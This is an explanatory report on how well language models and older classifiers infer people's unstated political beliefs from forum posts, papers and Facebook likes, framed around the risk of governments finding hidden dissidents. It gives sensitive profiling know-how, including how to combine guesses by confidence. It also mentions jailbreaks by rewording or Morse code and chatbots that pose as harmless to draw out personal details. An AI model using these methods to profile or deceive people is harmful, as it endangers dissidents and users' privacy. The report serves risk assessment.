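# How accurately language models infer unstated political beliefs from ordinary text

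## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Political inference means deducing people's political beliefs from data that does not state them. It is a form of attribute inference, which means working out any personal characteristic, such as age or income, from indirect evidence. Researchers have done this for more than a decade with records of behaviour such as Facebook likes and browsing histories. More recently they have turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can guess a person's politics from their ordinary writing. Such guesses are useful to campaigns and advertisers. They are also useful to governments that want to find their opponents, and in that case both right and wrong guesses can do serious harm.

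A comment under a post about commuting might read, "Stopped for a latte, missed my train, now I'm explaining myself to my boss." It doesn't mention politics, but a model asked to infer the writer's politics might well guess that they lean left, and the latte alone is some evidence for that. In *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, Mutz and Rao (2018) asked about 1,050 American coffee drinkers what they would order in a coffee shop in the morning, and 16% of liberals and 9% of conservatives chose a latte. At those rates, a group of 100 liberals and 100 conservatives would include 16 liberal and 9 conservative latte drinkers, so guessing "liberal" for each of them would be right 64% of the time.

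The latte alone supports only a weak guess. It raises the odds of "liberal" from even to 16 to 9, or a 64% chance. A second cue of the same strength would raise the chance to 76%, and a third to 85%, if each added new information. Cues often overlap, which makes the gain smaller.

### Three different targets

The latte figures concern ideology, a person's position on a scale of political belief, which Mutz and Rao measured on seven points from extremely conservative to extremely liberal. Ideology is different from political alignment, the party or camp a person sides with. The two are correlated in the United States, but a moderate can vote for the same party all their life, and a libertarian who wants low taxes and legal drugs has no obvious place on a left-right scale. Ideology and alignment also need different scoring, because a guess on a seven-point scale can be slightly wrong, while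 a guess between two parties is either right or wrong.

Concealed opposition to a government is even less closely tied to party affiliation. A hidden dissident, someone who opposes a government and conceals this from it, may be to the government's left or right, or may belong to the ruling party. Ground truth, the label that testers treat as correct when they score a guess, is also harder to get. Many American states record voters' party registration, and many people announce their party online, but nobody has a comparable list of hidden dissidents, because a person named on it would no longer be hidden. Accuracy at guessing party is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how well a model would find dissidents.

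An unstated belief is one that the writer holds but does not express in the text under analysis. If someone writes that business taxes are too high, a program that labels the comment "Republican" is only classifying a view the writer stated. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes surveillance based on stated views, in which the Chinese government used Anthropic's model Claude to grade posts for political sensitivity and pick people for questioning or closer monitoring.

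People may leave their political beliefs unstated without trying to conceal them. A man with a party flag on his porch who posts about carburettors has left politics out because it wasn't relevant. A dissident leaves it out on purpose, and may also avoid slang and hobby forums that could reveal their views, or post praise they don't mean. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on users of Debate.org and Reddit who had declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum. These users are much more like the man with the flag than the dissident.

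### Why ordinary text carries political signal

People with similar politics tend to live near one another. *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.* tracks every voter in the states that record party registration, and finds that Democrats and Republicans grew further apart geographically each year from 2008 to 2020, at every scale from the congressional district down to the census block. Generational turnover drove this more than people moving did. Any hint in a comment about where its author lives therefore also gives a little information about their politics. The missed train is one such hint, because it suggests the author lives in a city or its suburbs.

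People's social contacts follow a similar pattern. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* (Tonin, Lepri and Tizzoni, 2025) compared three kinds of contact across American counties: being in the same place for at least five minutes, living close by, and being friends on Facebook. Partisan separation was stronger in physical space than on Facebook. The share of graduates in a county was the best predictor of separation both in person and online, which suggests that signs of education in a text are also signs of politics. These are county averages, though, and an individual writer's contacts may differ from them.

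A person's job is a stronger cue to their politics than their taste in coffee. *The Politics of Aspiration* (Keskintürk, 2026) cites registration data in which almost 80% of librarians and social workers are Democrats and more than 65% of clergy and commercial pilots are Republicans, counting only the two main parties. Someone who complains about a library patron returning a wet book has therefore probably revealed more about their politics than someone who mentions drinking a latte. The paper also found, in surveys of 9.5 million students entering American colleges, that ideology already shaped which careers they hoped for. Michigan Ross' *Check politics at the door?* summarises a study that linked voter registrations to the job histories of tens of millions of workers. An average Democrat's co-workers were 11.7 percentage points more Democratic than an average Republican's, and a gap remained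 among people in the same city, industry and occupation.

Tastes also differ with politics. Using a long-running national survey, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) found that liberals prefer jazz, blues and reggae, while conservatives prefer gospel and country. Liberals are also more likely to read horoscopes. Age, schooling, class and similar traits left much of the link between politics and lifestyle unexplained. They think social interaction explains the rest. In their simulation, agents copied the opinions of others who already resembled them, and opinions with no intrinsic connection became aligned. Copying also amplified even tiny demographic differences in opinion.

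Mutz and Rao suggest a more direct explanation for the link between liberal views and lattes, which is that conservatives avoid a drink with a foreign name. They controlled separately for the number of nearby Starbucks branches, income and gender, and the link did not change. When they controlled for nationalism, defined as the belief that America is superior to other countries, its coefficient fell from 0.08 to 0.01. DellaPosta and his colleagues had already objected that a liking for foreign things cannot explain why liberals also favour home-grown New Age mysticism. Both explanations could be right, for different tastes.

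If nationalism explains the link between lattes and politics, then a writer's latte and French-sounding shampoo are partly the same evidence, and multiplying their odds overstates how strongly they indicate the writer's politics. And if many links between taste and politics grew out of copying and early accidents, there is no reason to expect the same links in another country. A model that learned mostly American associations might then be poor at identifying government opponents in Belarus from their musical tastes.

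People write about their towns, jobs and hobbies, so these shape their vocabulary. Some words have also come to signal political identity. Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was more confident about a writer's party when a text about cars mentioned Tesla or a text about music mentioned Taylor Swift.

### What a language model adds

Statisticians could use these patterns before language models existed. Older text classifiers learn which words go with which party from many texts labeled with the writer's party. Someone has to collect those texts and labels, and may have to start again for a new country, platform or target. These classifiers also learn little about words that rarely appear in their training texts.

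A language model needs no labelled examples for the task because it learned the associations during its general training on web text. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o a user's text and asked which party the user's position was closer to and how confident the model was, on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) show how a model can use a rare cue. A Reddit-style comment complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. The researchers tested eight attributes, including location, age and income but not politics. They estimated that the models did the profiling at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and in a 240th of the time.

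Older classifiers had to be trained on labeled examples, so a government with no list of known dissidents could not have used one to find them. It can now ask a language model to identify dissidents, but without labels it has no good way to measure how often the answers are wrong.

### Measuring accuracy on 100 people

Suppose a model guesses the party of 100 people, 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, with these results. A table like this is called a confusion matrix.

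| | Model guesses Democrat | Model guesses Republican | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual Democrats | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Actual Republicans | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Plain accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right, here 75 out of 100. The other measures depend on which group is the target, in this example the Democrats. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the group. The model flags 55 people as Democrats and 40 of them are, so its precision is 73%. Recall is the share of the group that the model flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the group whom the model flags, 15 out of 50, or 30%.

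F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is low if either one is low. For the Democrats, F1 is 0.76. For the Republicans, precision is 78%, recall is 70% and F1 is 0.74. Macro F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.75.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with a tie counting as half. The 100 people form 2,500 pairs of one Democrat and one Republican. If the model gives only a yes or a no, it ranks the Democrat higher in 1,400 pairs, ties in 950 and ranks the Republican higher in 150, for an AUC of 0.75. Finer scores would break the ties and could push the figure up or down. AUC does not depend on the cut-off for flagging people, so it is useful for comparing models. For the same reason, it does not measure how likely a false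 flag is.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 20 guesses and 18 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 14 are correct, it is overconfident. Researchers can treat a confidence score from 1 to 5 as a probability only after checking how often predictions with each score are correct.

Random guessing on this group of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans would on average label 25 of each party correctly, for an accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of about 0.5. A model that always answered "Democrat" would also be 50% accurate, but its macro F1 would be only 0.33 because it would never identify a Republican. These figures depend on the even split. In a group of 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans, always answering "Democrat" would be 90% accurate without telling the two parties apart. Lee and colleagues'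 Debate.org sample was nearly even, with 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats, so 0.5 is a fair baseline for their scores.

The latte example shows how much these measures can differ, even on a balanced group. Suppose a rule guesses "liberal" for latte drinkers and "conservative" for everyone else in a group of 100 liberals and 100 conservatives. Its precision is 64% and its false positive rate is only 9%, but its recall is 16%, and it classifies 107 of the 200 people correctly, an accuracy of 53.5%.

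The base rate, the share of the searched population that belongs to the group sought, matters because it affects some measures of accuracy. In a balanced test, the experimenters set it at 50%. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one group only, so they can stay the same when the base rate changes, provided the people are otherwise alike. Precision uses both groups and falls as the group sought becomes rarer, so most flags can be false in a search for a rare group. Calibration also gets worse, because a model whose 73% confidence is accurate on an even split is overconfident where the group is scarce.

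### What a model can do and what it will agree to do

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from an alignment evaluation, which assesses how inclined the model is to use its capabilities for harm. The paper treats resistance to malicious users as part of alignment. So when a model declines to profile a suspected dissident, its refusal is evidence about its alignment but almost no evidence about whether it could have produced the profile.

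Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition, but not finding a government's hidden opponents. They call the list non-exhaustive, and their examples of extreme harm include the "widespread disempowerment of publics", to which identifying dissidents on a large scale could plausibly contribute. They also warn that publishing evaluation results could spur investment in digital oppression. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a related test of locating people from fragmentary information.

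A high score alone does not make a capability dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on what a model adds to the tools a particular actor already has. A secret police force may have informers and phone records that a lone harasser usually lacks, so the same model might help one of them a lot and the other hardly at all.

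Refusals complicate the scoring. Suppose a model declines to answer for 40 of 100 people and is right about 45 of the other 60. It is 75% accurate when it answers, but if the testers count refusals as errors, its accuracy drops to 45%, below the 50% expected from coin flips. The 75% figure comes closer to measuring capability, unless the model mainly refused the hard cases. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, similarly scores knowledge, refusal and the harmfulness of answers separately, because a model may know hazardous facts and withhold them, or refuse most requests and give real help on the few it answers.

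Definitions of capability differ in how hard the tester has to try. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) defines it as what a model can do when asked directly under benign conditions. Shevlane and colleagues want testers to also draw out latent capabilities by rewording prompts or fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples). The broader definition is the relevant one for a government with its own engineers, who can use these methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Political profiling may not need such a trick. A model that refuses to answer "Is this man a dissident?" may still answer when asked which newspaper he would probably enjoy.

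## Tests of language models on forum posts and other writing

In the most direct test of political inference from text, Lee and colleagues asked two language models to guess the party of people who post on Debate.org and Reddit. Using posts on topics other than politics, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.685 for Debate.org users and 0.799 for Reddit users, or roughly 69 and 80 correct guesses per 100 people, compared with 50 for coin flips. These figures probably overstate how well the model infers unstated beliefs, because many of the supposedly non-political posts contained political opinions.

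### The users and their posts

Debate.org hosted written debates in which one member argued for a proposition and another against it. Members could name their party on their profile, and 3,511 named one of the two main American parties. These members wrote 22,265 arguments in debates between 2007 and 2018. Whoever started a debate filed it under one of 23 categories, such as Religion, Music or Cars. Lee and colleagues treated the Politics category as political text and the other 22 as general text.

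Reddit profiles have no field for a party, so the researchers relied on who commented in two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They collected everyone who had commented on the most popular submissions of the past month, dropped people whose comments had a negative average score, and picked 1,000 users at random from each forum. Then they gathered up to 100 recent comments by each user and threw out any from the two partisan forums. This left 1,992 users. Most Reddit comments are a few words long, so the researchers joined everything a user had written in one forum into a single text. GPT-4o sorted the forums into the same 23 categories based on their descriptions.

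The Reddit sample dates from around September 2024, less than two months before a presidential election, when ordinary forums probably had more political discussion than usual.

### What the prompts contained

The prompt templates in the paper's supplement don't include the name of the forum, the title of the debate or the topic category, so the models had to work from the user's words, which often revealed the topic. GPT-4o's prompt included no examples. The other model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, is much smaller and free to download. It often failed to answer in the required format, so its prompt included two sample answers, one about universal healthcare and one about business taxes.

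Leaving out the forum's name made the task harder, because such names can be more informative than the text. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) had GPT-4o classify news articles as liberal, neutral or conservative. On one set of articles, it was right 50% of the time when given the headline and 88% of the time when given only the outlet's name. A police officer looking through someone's Reddit account would also see the forum names that these prompts left out.

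Refusals can't have affected the scores much, because GPT-4o gave a correctly formatted answer for 96% of the Debate.org texts and 97% of the Reddit texts.

### From one text to one person

On single texts, with political and general texts combined, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. These results are weak, but the models also rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5, and the ratings were informative. GPT-4o's guesses were about as good as chance when its confidence was lowest, and its macro F1 was above 0.8 when its confidence was highest.

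Lee and colleagues combined the guesses about each user in three ways. Take an invented Republican who has written in five forums, with these guesses from the model:

| Forum topic | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Democrat | 1 |
| Films | Democrat | 2 |
| Music | Democrat | 2 |
| Personal finance | Republican | 3 |
| Hunting | Republican | 4 |

A majority vote ignores confidence. Three of the five guesses are "Democrat", so the vote gives the wrong answer.

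A confidence-weighted average counts each Democratic guess as 0 and each Republican guess as 1, and weights each guess by its confidence. The Republican guesses have a combined weight of 7 out of 12, so the average is 0.58, which rounds to 1, or Republican.

The maximum-confidence method takes a majority vote among only the user's texts with the highest confidence score. Here only the hunting text has that score, so the answer is again Republican.

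The last two methods can disagree. If the guess from the personal finance text had been "Democrat", the weighted average would have been 4 out of 12, or 0.33, which rounds to Democrat. The maximum-confidence method would still have produced "Republican", based on one text.

Although it relies on so little text, the maximum-confidence method was the most accurate of the three in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text. Low-confidence guesses are mostly noise, and the models make many of them for a user with many bland texts. The table gives GPT-4o's macro F1, with the maximum-confidence method in the second and third rows.

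| | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One general text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| All of a user's general texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| All of a user's political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Combining a user's texts helped far more on Reddit than on Debate.org, probably because the Reddit users had written more of them. They averaged 21 texts on general topics, compared with 5 on Debate.org. Having more texts makes it more likely that at least one reveals the user's politics. On average, the method kept only 2.4 of the 21 Reddit texts.

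Other figures in the supplement support this explanation. To compare GPT-4o with older classifiers, the researchers also tested it on a fifth of the data at a time. Its score fell from 0.799 to 0.689 on general Reddit text and from 0.685 to 0.649 on Debate.org. GPT-4o needed no training for the task, so the drop makes sense only if each fifth contained just some of each user's texts. The 0.799 therefore applies to people who have written many comments, and someone who posts rarely would be harder to classify.

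### Which topics give people away

GPT-4o inferred Debate.org users' political beliefs almost as well from their posts on religion as from their posts on politics, with user-level scores of 0.742 and 0.750. It scored 0.698 on science posts and 0.687 on health posts, and much lower on posts about sports, music, fashion and films.

The ranking of topics was fairly stable across models and sites. The topics that were easy for GPT-4o tended to be easy for Llama too, with a correlation of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit. GPT-4o's topic scores on the two sites correlated at 0.67. Entertainment was more revealing on Reddit, possibly because the Reddit posts are more recent and taste in entertainment has become more partisan.

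Lee and colleagues tested two explanations for why some topics reveal more about people's politics than others. One is that discussions of religion or economics resemble discussions of politics. They measured this by converting texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. On Debate.org, the closer a topic's debate titles were to those of political debates, the more accurate the model was (a correlation of 0.62). The other explanation is that some topics attract people who also argue about politics and bring their vocabulary with them. The share of users a topic had in common with the Politics category predicted accuracy about equally well (0.63). People who like arguing about politics also make other discussions more political, so the two measures correlate with each other and these data can't show which matters more.

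Either way, a cautious person who writes only about football and films would be harder to classify than these averages suggest.

### How much of the general text was political

Topic labels do not reliably indicate whether a text contains political opinions. The most-used Reddit forums classified as general included r/MarchAgainstNazis (filed under Society), r/Anarcho_Capitalism (Philosophy), r/climateskeptics (Science) and r/FOXNEWS (News). On Debate.org, people argued about abortion under Health and the minimum wage under Economics.

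The word-level results show the same pattern. For each word, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts in a category that contained it. Words such as "penny" in Economics and "foods" in Health had the lowest averages. "Tax", "abortion" and "climate" had averages among the highest, as did cultural markers such as "boomer" in Entertainment. GPT-4o also guessed more accurately on texts that contained high-confidence words.

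Some of these words, like the latte, are associated with one party. Democrats on Reddit were much more likely than Republicans to mention Rivian, a maker of electric trucks, so the mention alone is evidence. But both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often on Debate.org, so the model must be using what the writer says about them. Lee and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that models pick up cues from context, but the most obvious such cue is the writer's opinion. Someone who argues in a Health debate that abortion should be illegal has stated a political belief.

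The averages also don't prove that any particular word raised the model's confidence, since "Tesla" may appear in texts that are political for other reasons. Deleting the word and asking the model again would be a better test.

Stated opinions are much easier to classify. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model than the Llama above, on short political statements. The model classified them as left or right with 98% accuracy on one set and 84.5% on another, taken from a survey of Trump and Harris supporters. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, cites Petter Törnberg's finding that GPT-4 classified political tweets better than expert human coders did.

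A few openly political texts among the general ones could therefore raise the user-level scores considerably. The maximum-confidence method makes this worse because it tends to select such texts. If a user has 20 bland texts and one rant about abortion, the rant will probably determine the prediction.

To check for this problem, the researchers trained a classifier on half of the users to separate texts in the Politics category from the rest, then used it to remove political-looking texts from the other half's general writing. GPT-4o's user-level score on Debate.org was then 0.670, close to the 0.685 it got on all users' unfiltered text. On Reddit it was 0.722, well below the unfiltered score of 0.799. The filter mostly removed texts on which the models had been confident.

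Lee and colleagues conclude that their results are robust. The filtered scores are well above 0.5, so the models were not relying only on the most political texts. But the Reddit filter was weak, with a macro F1 of 0.673 at recognising political texts, against 0.800 for the Debate.org filter. It was also trained on labels that classed r/MarchAgainstNazis as general, so many texts that state a political opinion probably remained after filtering. For unstated beliefs, 0.67 to 0.72 is therefore a better estimate than 0.8, and the true figure could be lower. Someone would have to read the texts behind the model's most confident guesses and mark which ones state a political view to settle the question.

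The bland texts also contributed little in the filtered Reddit results. With a majority vote over all of a user's remaining general texts, GPT-4o scored 0.613 and Llama scored 0.502, which is chance level. With only the most confident texts, GPT-4o scored 0.722 and Llama scored 0.745.

If 21 guesses were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 83% of the time. Combining the guesses worked less well than that, so the errors probably repeat from one text to the next. For example, a model that answered "Democrat" whenever it found no clue would be wrong about every bland text by a Republican, and collecting more of that person's recipes and film reviews wouldn't help.

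### Older classifiers and human readers

Lee and colleagues also trained five kinds of conventional classifier on labelled posts. On single general texts from Debate.org, the best of them scored 0.612 and GPT-4o scored 0.619, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Reddit the best classifier scored 0.579, below GPT-4o's 0.606 but above Llama's 0.520.

Some of the classifiers' success on Debate.org may have come from learning the habits of a few prolific members. When the researchers limited each member to 10 texts, the best classifier's score fell to 0.577, while GPT-4o's rose slightly to 0.628.

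GPT-4o's lead was larger when predictions were made for each user rather than each text, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. With a majority vote for both, GPT-4o scored 0.642 on general Reddit text and the best classifier scored 0.619. Most of GPT-4o's further improvement came from using its confidence scores. Some of the classifiers, such as logistic regression, also calculate a probability for every guess, which the researchers could have used in the same way. They didn't, because they said the classifiers don't produce confidence scores. GPT-4o's clearest advantage is that it did at least as well as the classifiers without any labelled examples.

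There is no good human baseline for this task. Five of the researchers guessed the party behind 50 Reddit comments and were right 85% of the time on average, while their majority verdict was right 92% of the time. But the comments came from r/Conservative and r/democrats, and the five also saw the title of the submission under discussion. The researchers ran this exercise to check that people with well-received comments in a partisan forum support that party. It doesn't measure how well people can guess politics from posts about cars. Even with such political material, agreement among the five was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.576 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

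People seem to find very little political information in text with no obvious clues. For *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators judged whether they could infer the writer's political orientation from each of 120 social posts that had passed an automatic filter for demographic information. At least two of the three thought they could for only one post.

A model might still do better than chance on the other 119, because the annotators only said whether an inference was possible and didn't have to guess. As with the latte, a cue that seems to reveal nothing can still make a guess slightly better than chance. To compare people with models, researchers would need to have both guess each writer's party from the same non-political texts.

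### Newer models and other personal attributes

As of December 2026, both models in the Debate.org and Reddit test are more than two years old and far behind the best available. A limited search found no similar test of newer models, and none in another language or country. Newer models may well do better, since they know more and reason better. GPT-4o usually beat the much smaller Llama, which also suggests that general ability helps. But Llama scored higher on filtered Reddit text, so more capable models may not always do better.

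Researchers have paid little attention to attribute inference of any kind. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with models leaking their training data or with cryptographic protection. Attribute inference and two other topics made up the remaining 8%.

Most tests of attribute inference don't cover political beliefs. The best known, by Staab and colleagues, used 520 Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time.

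The 85% applies only to attributes that a human reader could work out. The researchers labeled the profiles by reading them, which took about 112 hours. They produced 1,184 labels, or 28% of the 4,160 possible for eight attributes and 520 people. They had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The result therefore doesn't mean that a model can work out 85% of such facts about a random Reddit user. However, the human readers could see forum names that the models could not, which makes the models' agreement with them more impressive.

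*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, points out that human readers can make the same inferences, so models only speed them up. That fairly describes the experiment, but speed may be what matters most for surveillance. Human readers took about 13 minutes per profile, and no police force has enough officers to spend that long on every citizen's Reddit history.

Staab and colleagues also tested chatbots that pose as something harmless, such as a travel assistant, and steer the conversation towards questions that reveal personal details. This already worked in simulated conversations with models from 2023. A government that ran a popular chatbot could in principle use the same method to learn about users' political views, instead of waiting for them to write something revealing.

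The researchers did not release the Reddit profiles they used, so later work often uses SynthPAI, a public dataset introduced in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024). It contains more than 7,800 Reddit-style comments written by language models playing invented people (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, *SPARC*, 2026). The comments are labelled for the same eight attributes as in the earlier test, none of them political. Political labels would be easy to add, but a test on invented people would partly measure whether one model recognises another's stereotypes of how Democrats and Republicans write.

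GraphProfiler, by Khan, He and colleagues (2026), is a recent system that uses SynthPAI. It reads each of a person's posts separately and records the people, places, jobs and habits in it, along with the links between them. Every item in the resulting network points back to the post it came from. To infer an attribute such as income, the system retrieves the relevant part of the network and makes a guess, citing the posts that support it.

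GraphProfiler inferred 86.7% of SynthPAI attributes correctly. The simpler method of Staab and colleagues, which puts all the posts into one prompt, got 88.7%. Both used GPT-4o, so the results compare the methods but don't show how newer models would perform. On 208 real Reddit users, GraphProfiler inferred age and sex with 84.6% accuracy. The simpler method reached 92.1% but failed on seven users because their histories were too long for a single prompt.

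The information that revealed people's attributes was concentrated in a few posts. For the real Reddit users, the posts that GraphProfiler cited typically made up about 3% of a person's history. From those posts alone, a model could infer 51.9% of the attributes, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Similarly, most of the accuracy of the political guesses on Reddit came from a few texts.

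Citations could also make a wrong guess look convincing. Khan and colleagues showed two annotators sets of posts without saying which ones the system had cited and which were random. The annotators thought the cited posts supported the inference in 85% of cases and the random posts did in 33%. An official who wants to believe that someone is disloyal might find support in random posts even more often.

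A few studies have tested newer models on other attributes. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open models inferred attributes such as age and location with about 50% accuracy. That is much lower than the 85% on the Reddit profiles, but the texts and models differ, so it isn't evidence that models have got worse. Accuracy fell below 5% when the researchers rewrote revealing passages and added a string of characters that makes a model refuse to answer. Writers could protect themselves this way, although it might fail against a model that rarely refuses.

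Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-5-mini, on podcast transcripts. The models had to judge whether two speakers were the same person, or whether they shared a sex, age group or accent. The models did better than chance on sex and accent but were close to chance on age.

In the test of whether two speakers were the same person, two models had almost the same AUC. But when the researchers set each model's cut-off so that it wrongly accepted only 1% of non-matching pairs, one found more than twice as many true matches as the other. This is their most relevant result for political searches, because two models could have similar AUCs for political inference and still differ greatly in how many people they correctly identify when false accusations have to be rare.

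### Economists' journal articles

Few of the texts above come from writers who were trying to keep politics out of them. Academic economists are a somewhat better example, because most don't announce a party and their profession expects research papers to be neutral. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) tested whether economists' politics shows in their writing anyway.

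The study's ground truth was political behaviour. The researchers matched members of the American Economic Association to public records of campaign donations and to signatures on 35 petitions, for example for and against tax increases. They classed someone as left-leaning or right-leaning if the donations and petitions agreed, or if only one of the two was available. Of the 238 economists who had both donated and signed petitions, none had donated to one side and signed petitions for the other. This suggests that the labels are reliable, and they don't depend on anyone's reading of the articles.

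That gave the researchers 2,471 economists with known leanings, who had written about 20,000 papers. The study used a conventional classifier, not a language model. The classifier counted phrases, kept those that one side used significantly more often, and combined them to estimate each author's leaning. The researchers tested it on economists it had not trained on, and removed from the training data any papers those economists had co-written.

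The program's AUC was 0.690, and it rose to 0.718 when the program made separate predictions for each field of economics and averaged them. The correlation between predicted and actual leaning was at most 0.37, so the program would misjudge many people.

Most of the phrases that indicated an author's politics were technical. "Food stamps" and "health insurance" suggested a left-leaning author, while "stock return" and "rent seeking" suggested a right-leaning one. These differences mainly reflect which subjects people choose to study, but some phrases were still informative within a field. The same phrase could also indicate opposite leanings in different fields. "Transaction cost" was a sign of right-leaning authors in research on labour discrimination and of left-leaning authors in research on macroeconomic policy. About a third of the phrases that were informative in more than one field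 switched sides in this way. A fixed list of phrases would therefore work badly, and a language model might do better than this program did because it can take context into account.

Some of the signal may also come from the papers' conclusions. Economists whom the program placed further to the right tended to report results that favour right-leaning policies. In research on how top earners respond to taxes, the optimal top tax rate is 77% using the most left-wing authors' estimate and 60% using the most right-wing authors' estimate. A reader who knows the field could treat such a result as a clue to the author's politics, even if the paper never recommends a policy.

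So a professional norm of neutrality doesn't remove all traces of a writer's politics. But these economists had donated money or signed petitions under their own names, so they weren't keeping their views secret. They also had no reason to fear that someone would search their papers for signs of disloyalty.

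## Predictions from likes, browsing and activity records

Digital traces are records of behaviour, such as likes, page visits and forum memberships. They include the forum names that Lee and colleagues left out of their prompts. A good model trained on thousands of labelled users can use such records to assign about four in five people to the correct one of two opposed camps. The results are much weaker when people in the middle are included, and two studies of German internet users found that browsing histories revealed little about their politics.

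### How a predictor learns from likes

Most of these studies use supervised learning, in which a program learns from people whose politics the researchers already know. The program's input is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a Facebook page. A cell contains 1 if the user liked the page and 0 if not. Almost every cell is 0, because each user likes only a tiny fraction of the pages.

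The next step compresses the table using singular value decomposition, which finds pages that the same people tend to like and replaces the thousands of columns with a few hundred or fewer. Each new column is a weighted sum of the old ones. Suppose hunting and country music pages each have a weight of 0.7 in new column A, and jazz and yoga pages each have a weight of 0.7 in new column B. Someone who likes only the hunting and country music pages then scores 1.4 on A and 0 on B.

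The program then fits a logistic regression, a formula that turns a user's scores into a probability. It sets the coefficients so that these probabilities match the users' known labels as closely as possible. In this invented example, the log-odds of being a Republican are A minus B.

| | Hunting | Country music | Jazz | Yoga | A minus B | Chance of Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 80% |
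| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.4 | 20% |

Compression helps the program use rare pages. If only three labelled users like a particular banjo maker, the program can't learn much from them directly. But if those three also like country music, the banjo page gets a weight in column A, and the program can use that weight to make a prediction about a fourth fan.

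Finally, the researchers test the model on held-out users, whose labels they didn't use to fit it. Without this step, a model could score well by fitting quirks of the users in the training data. A common method is ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the users into ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once.

### Facebook likes in 2013

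*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known study of this kind. It used data from 58,466 American volunteers who used a Facebook app called myPersonality and had together liked 55,814 different pages or other items. The researchers compressed the table of users and likes to 100 columns and used ten-fold cross-validation. They had political labels for only 9,752 people, taken from their Facebook profiles.

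The AUC for politics was 0.85, compared with 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for sex and 0.60 for whether a person's parents had separated before the person turned 21. The paper calls the two political groups liberals and conservatives in one place and Democrats and Republicans in another, so it is unclear whether the 0.85 is for predicting ideology or party affiliation.

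The model also had access to openly political likes. Liking Barack Obama's page, one of the paper's examples, comes close to stating a political preference. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model must have relied mostly on indirect cues to predict sexual orientation. The researchers gave no comparable figure for politics.

The study also doesn't establish how many likes a political prediction needs. The figure of 68 in the paper is the median number of likes per person, not a minimum. To see how accuracy grew with more data, the researchers made predictions from random subsets of the likes of 500 users who had at least 300 each. Even one like helped a little, and each extra like added less than the one before, but they reported this only for sex, age and openness to experience (a personality trait).

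### Why an AUC of 0.85 doesn't mean 85% of people

The paper's abstract describes the AUC as correctly discriminating between Democrats and Republicans "in 85% of cases". This means that the model ranks 85% of pairs of one Democrat and one Republican in the right order. Readers can easily mistake the figure for the share of individuals classified correctly. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, for example, reports that likes can predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes "in more than 80% of the cases", without mentioning pairs.

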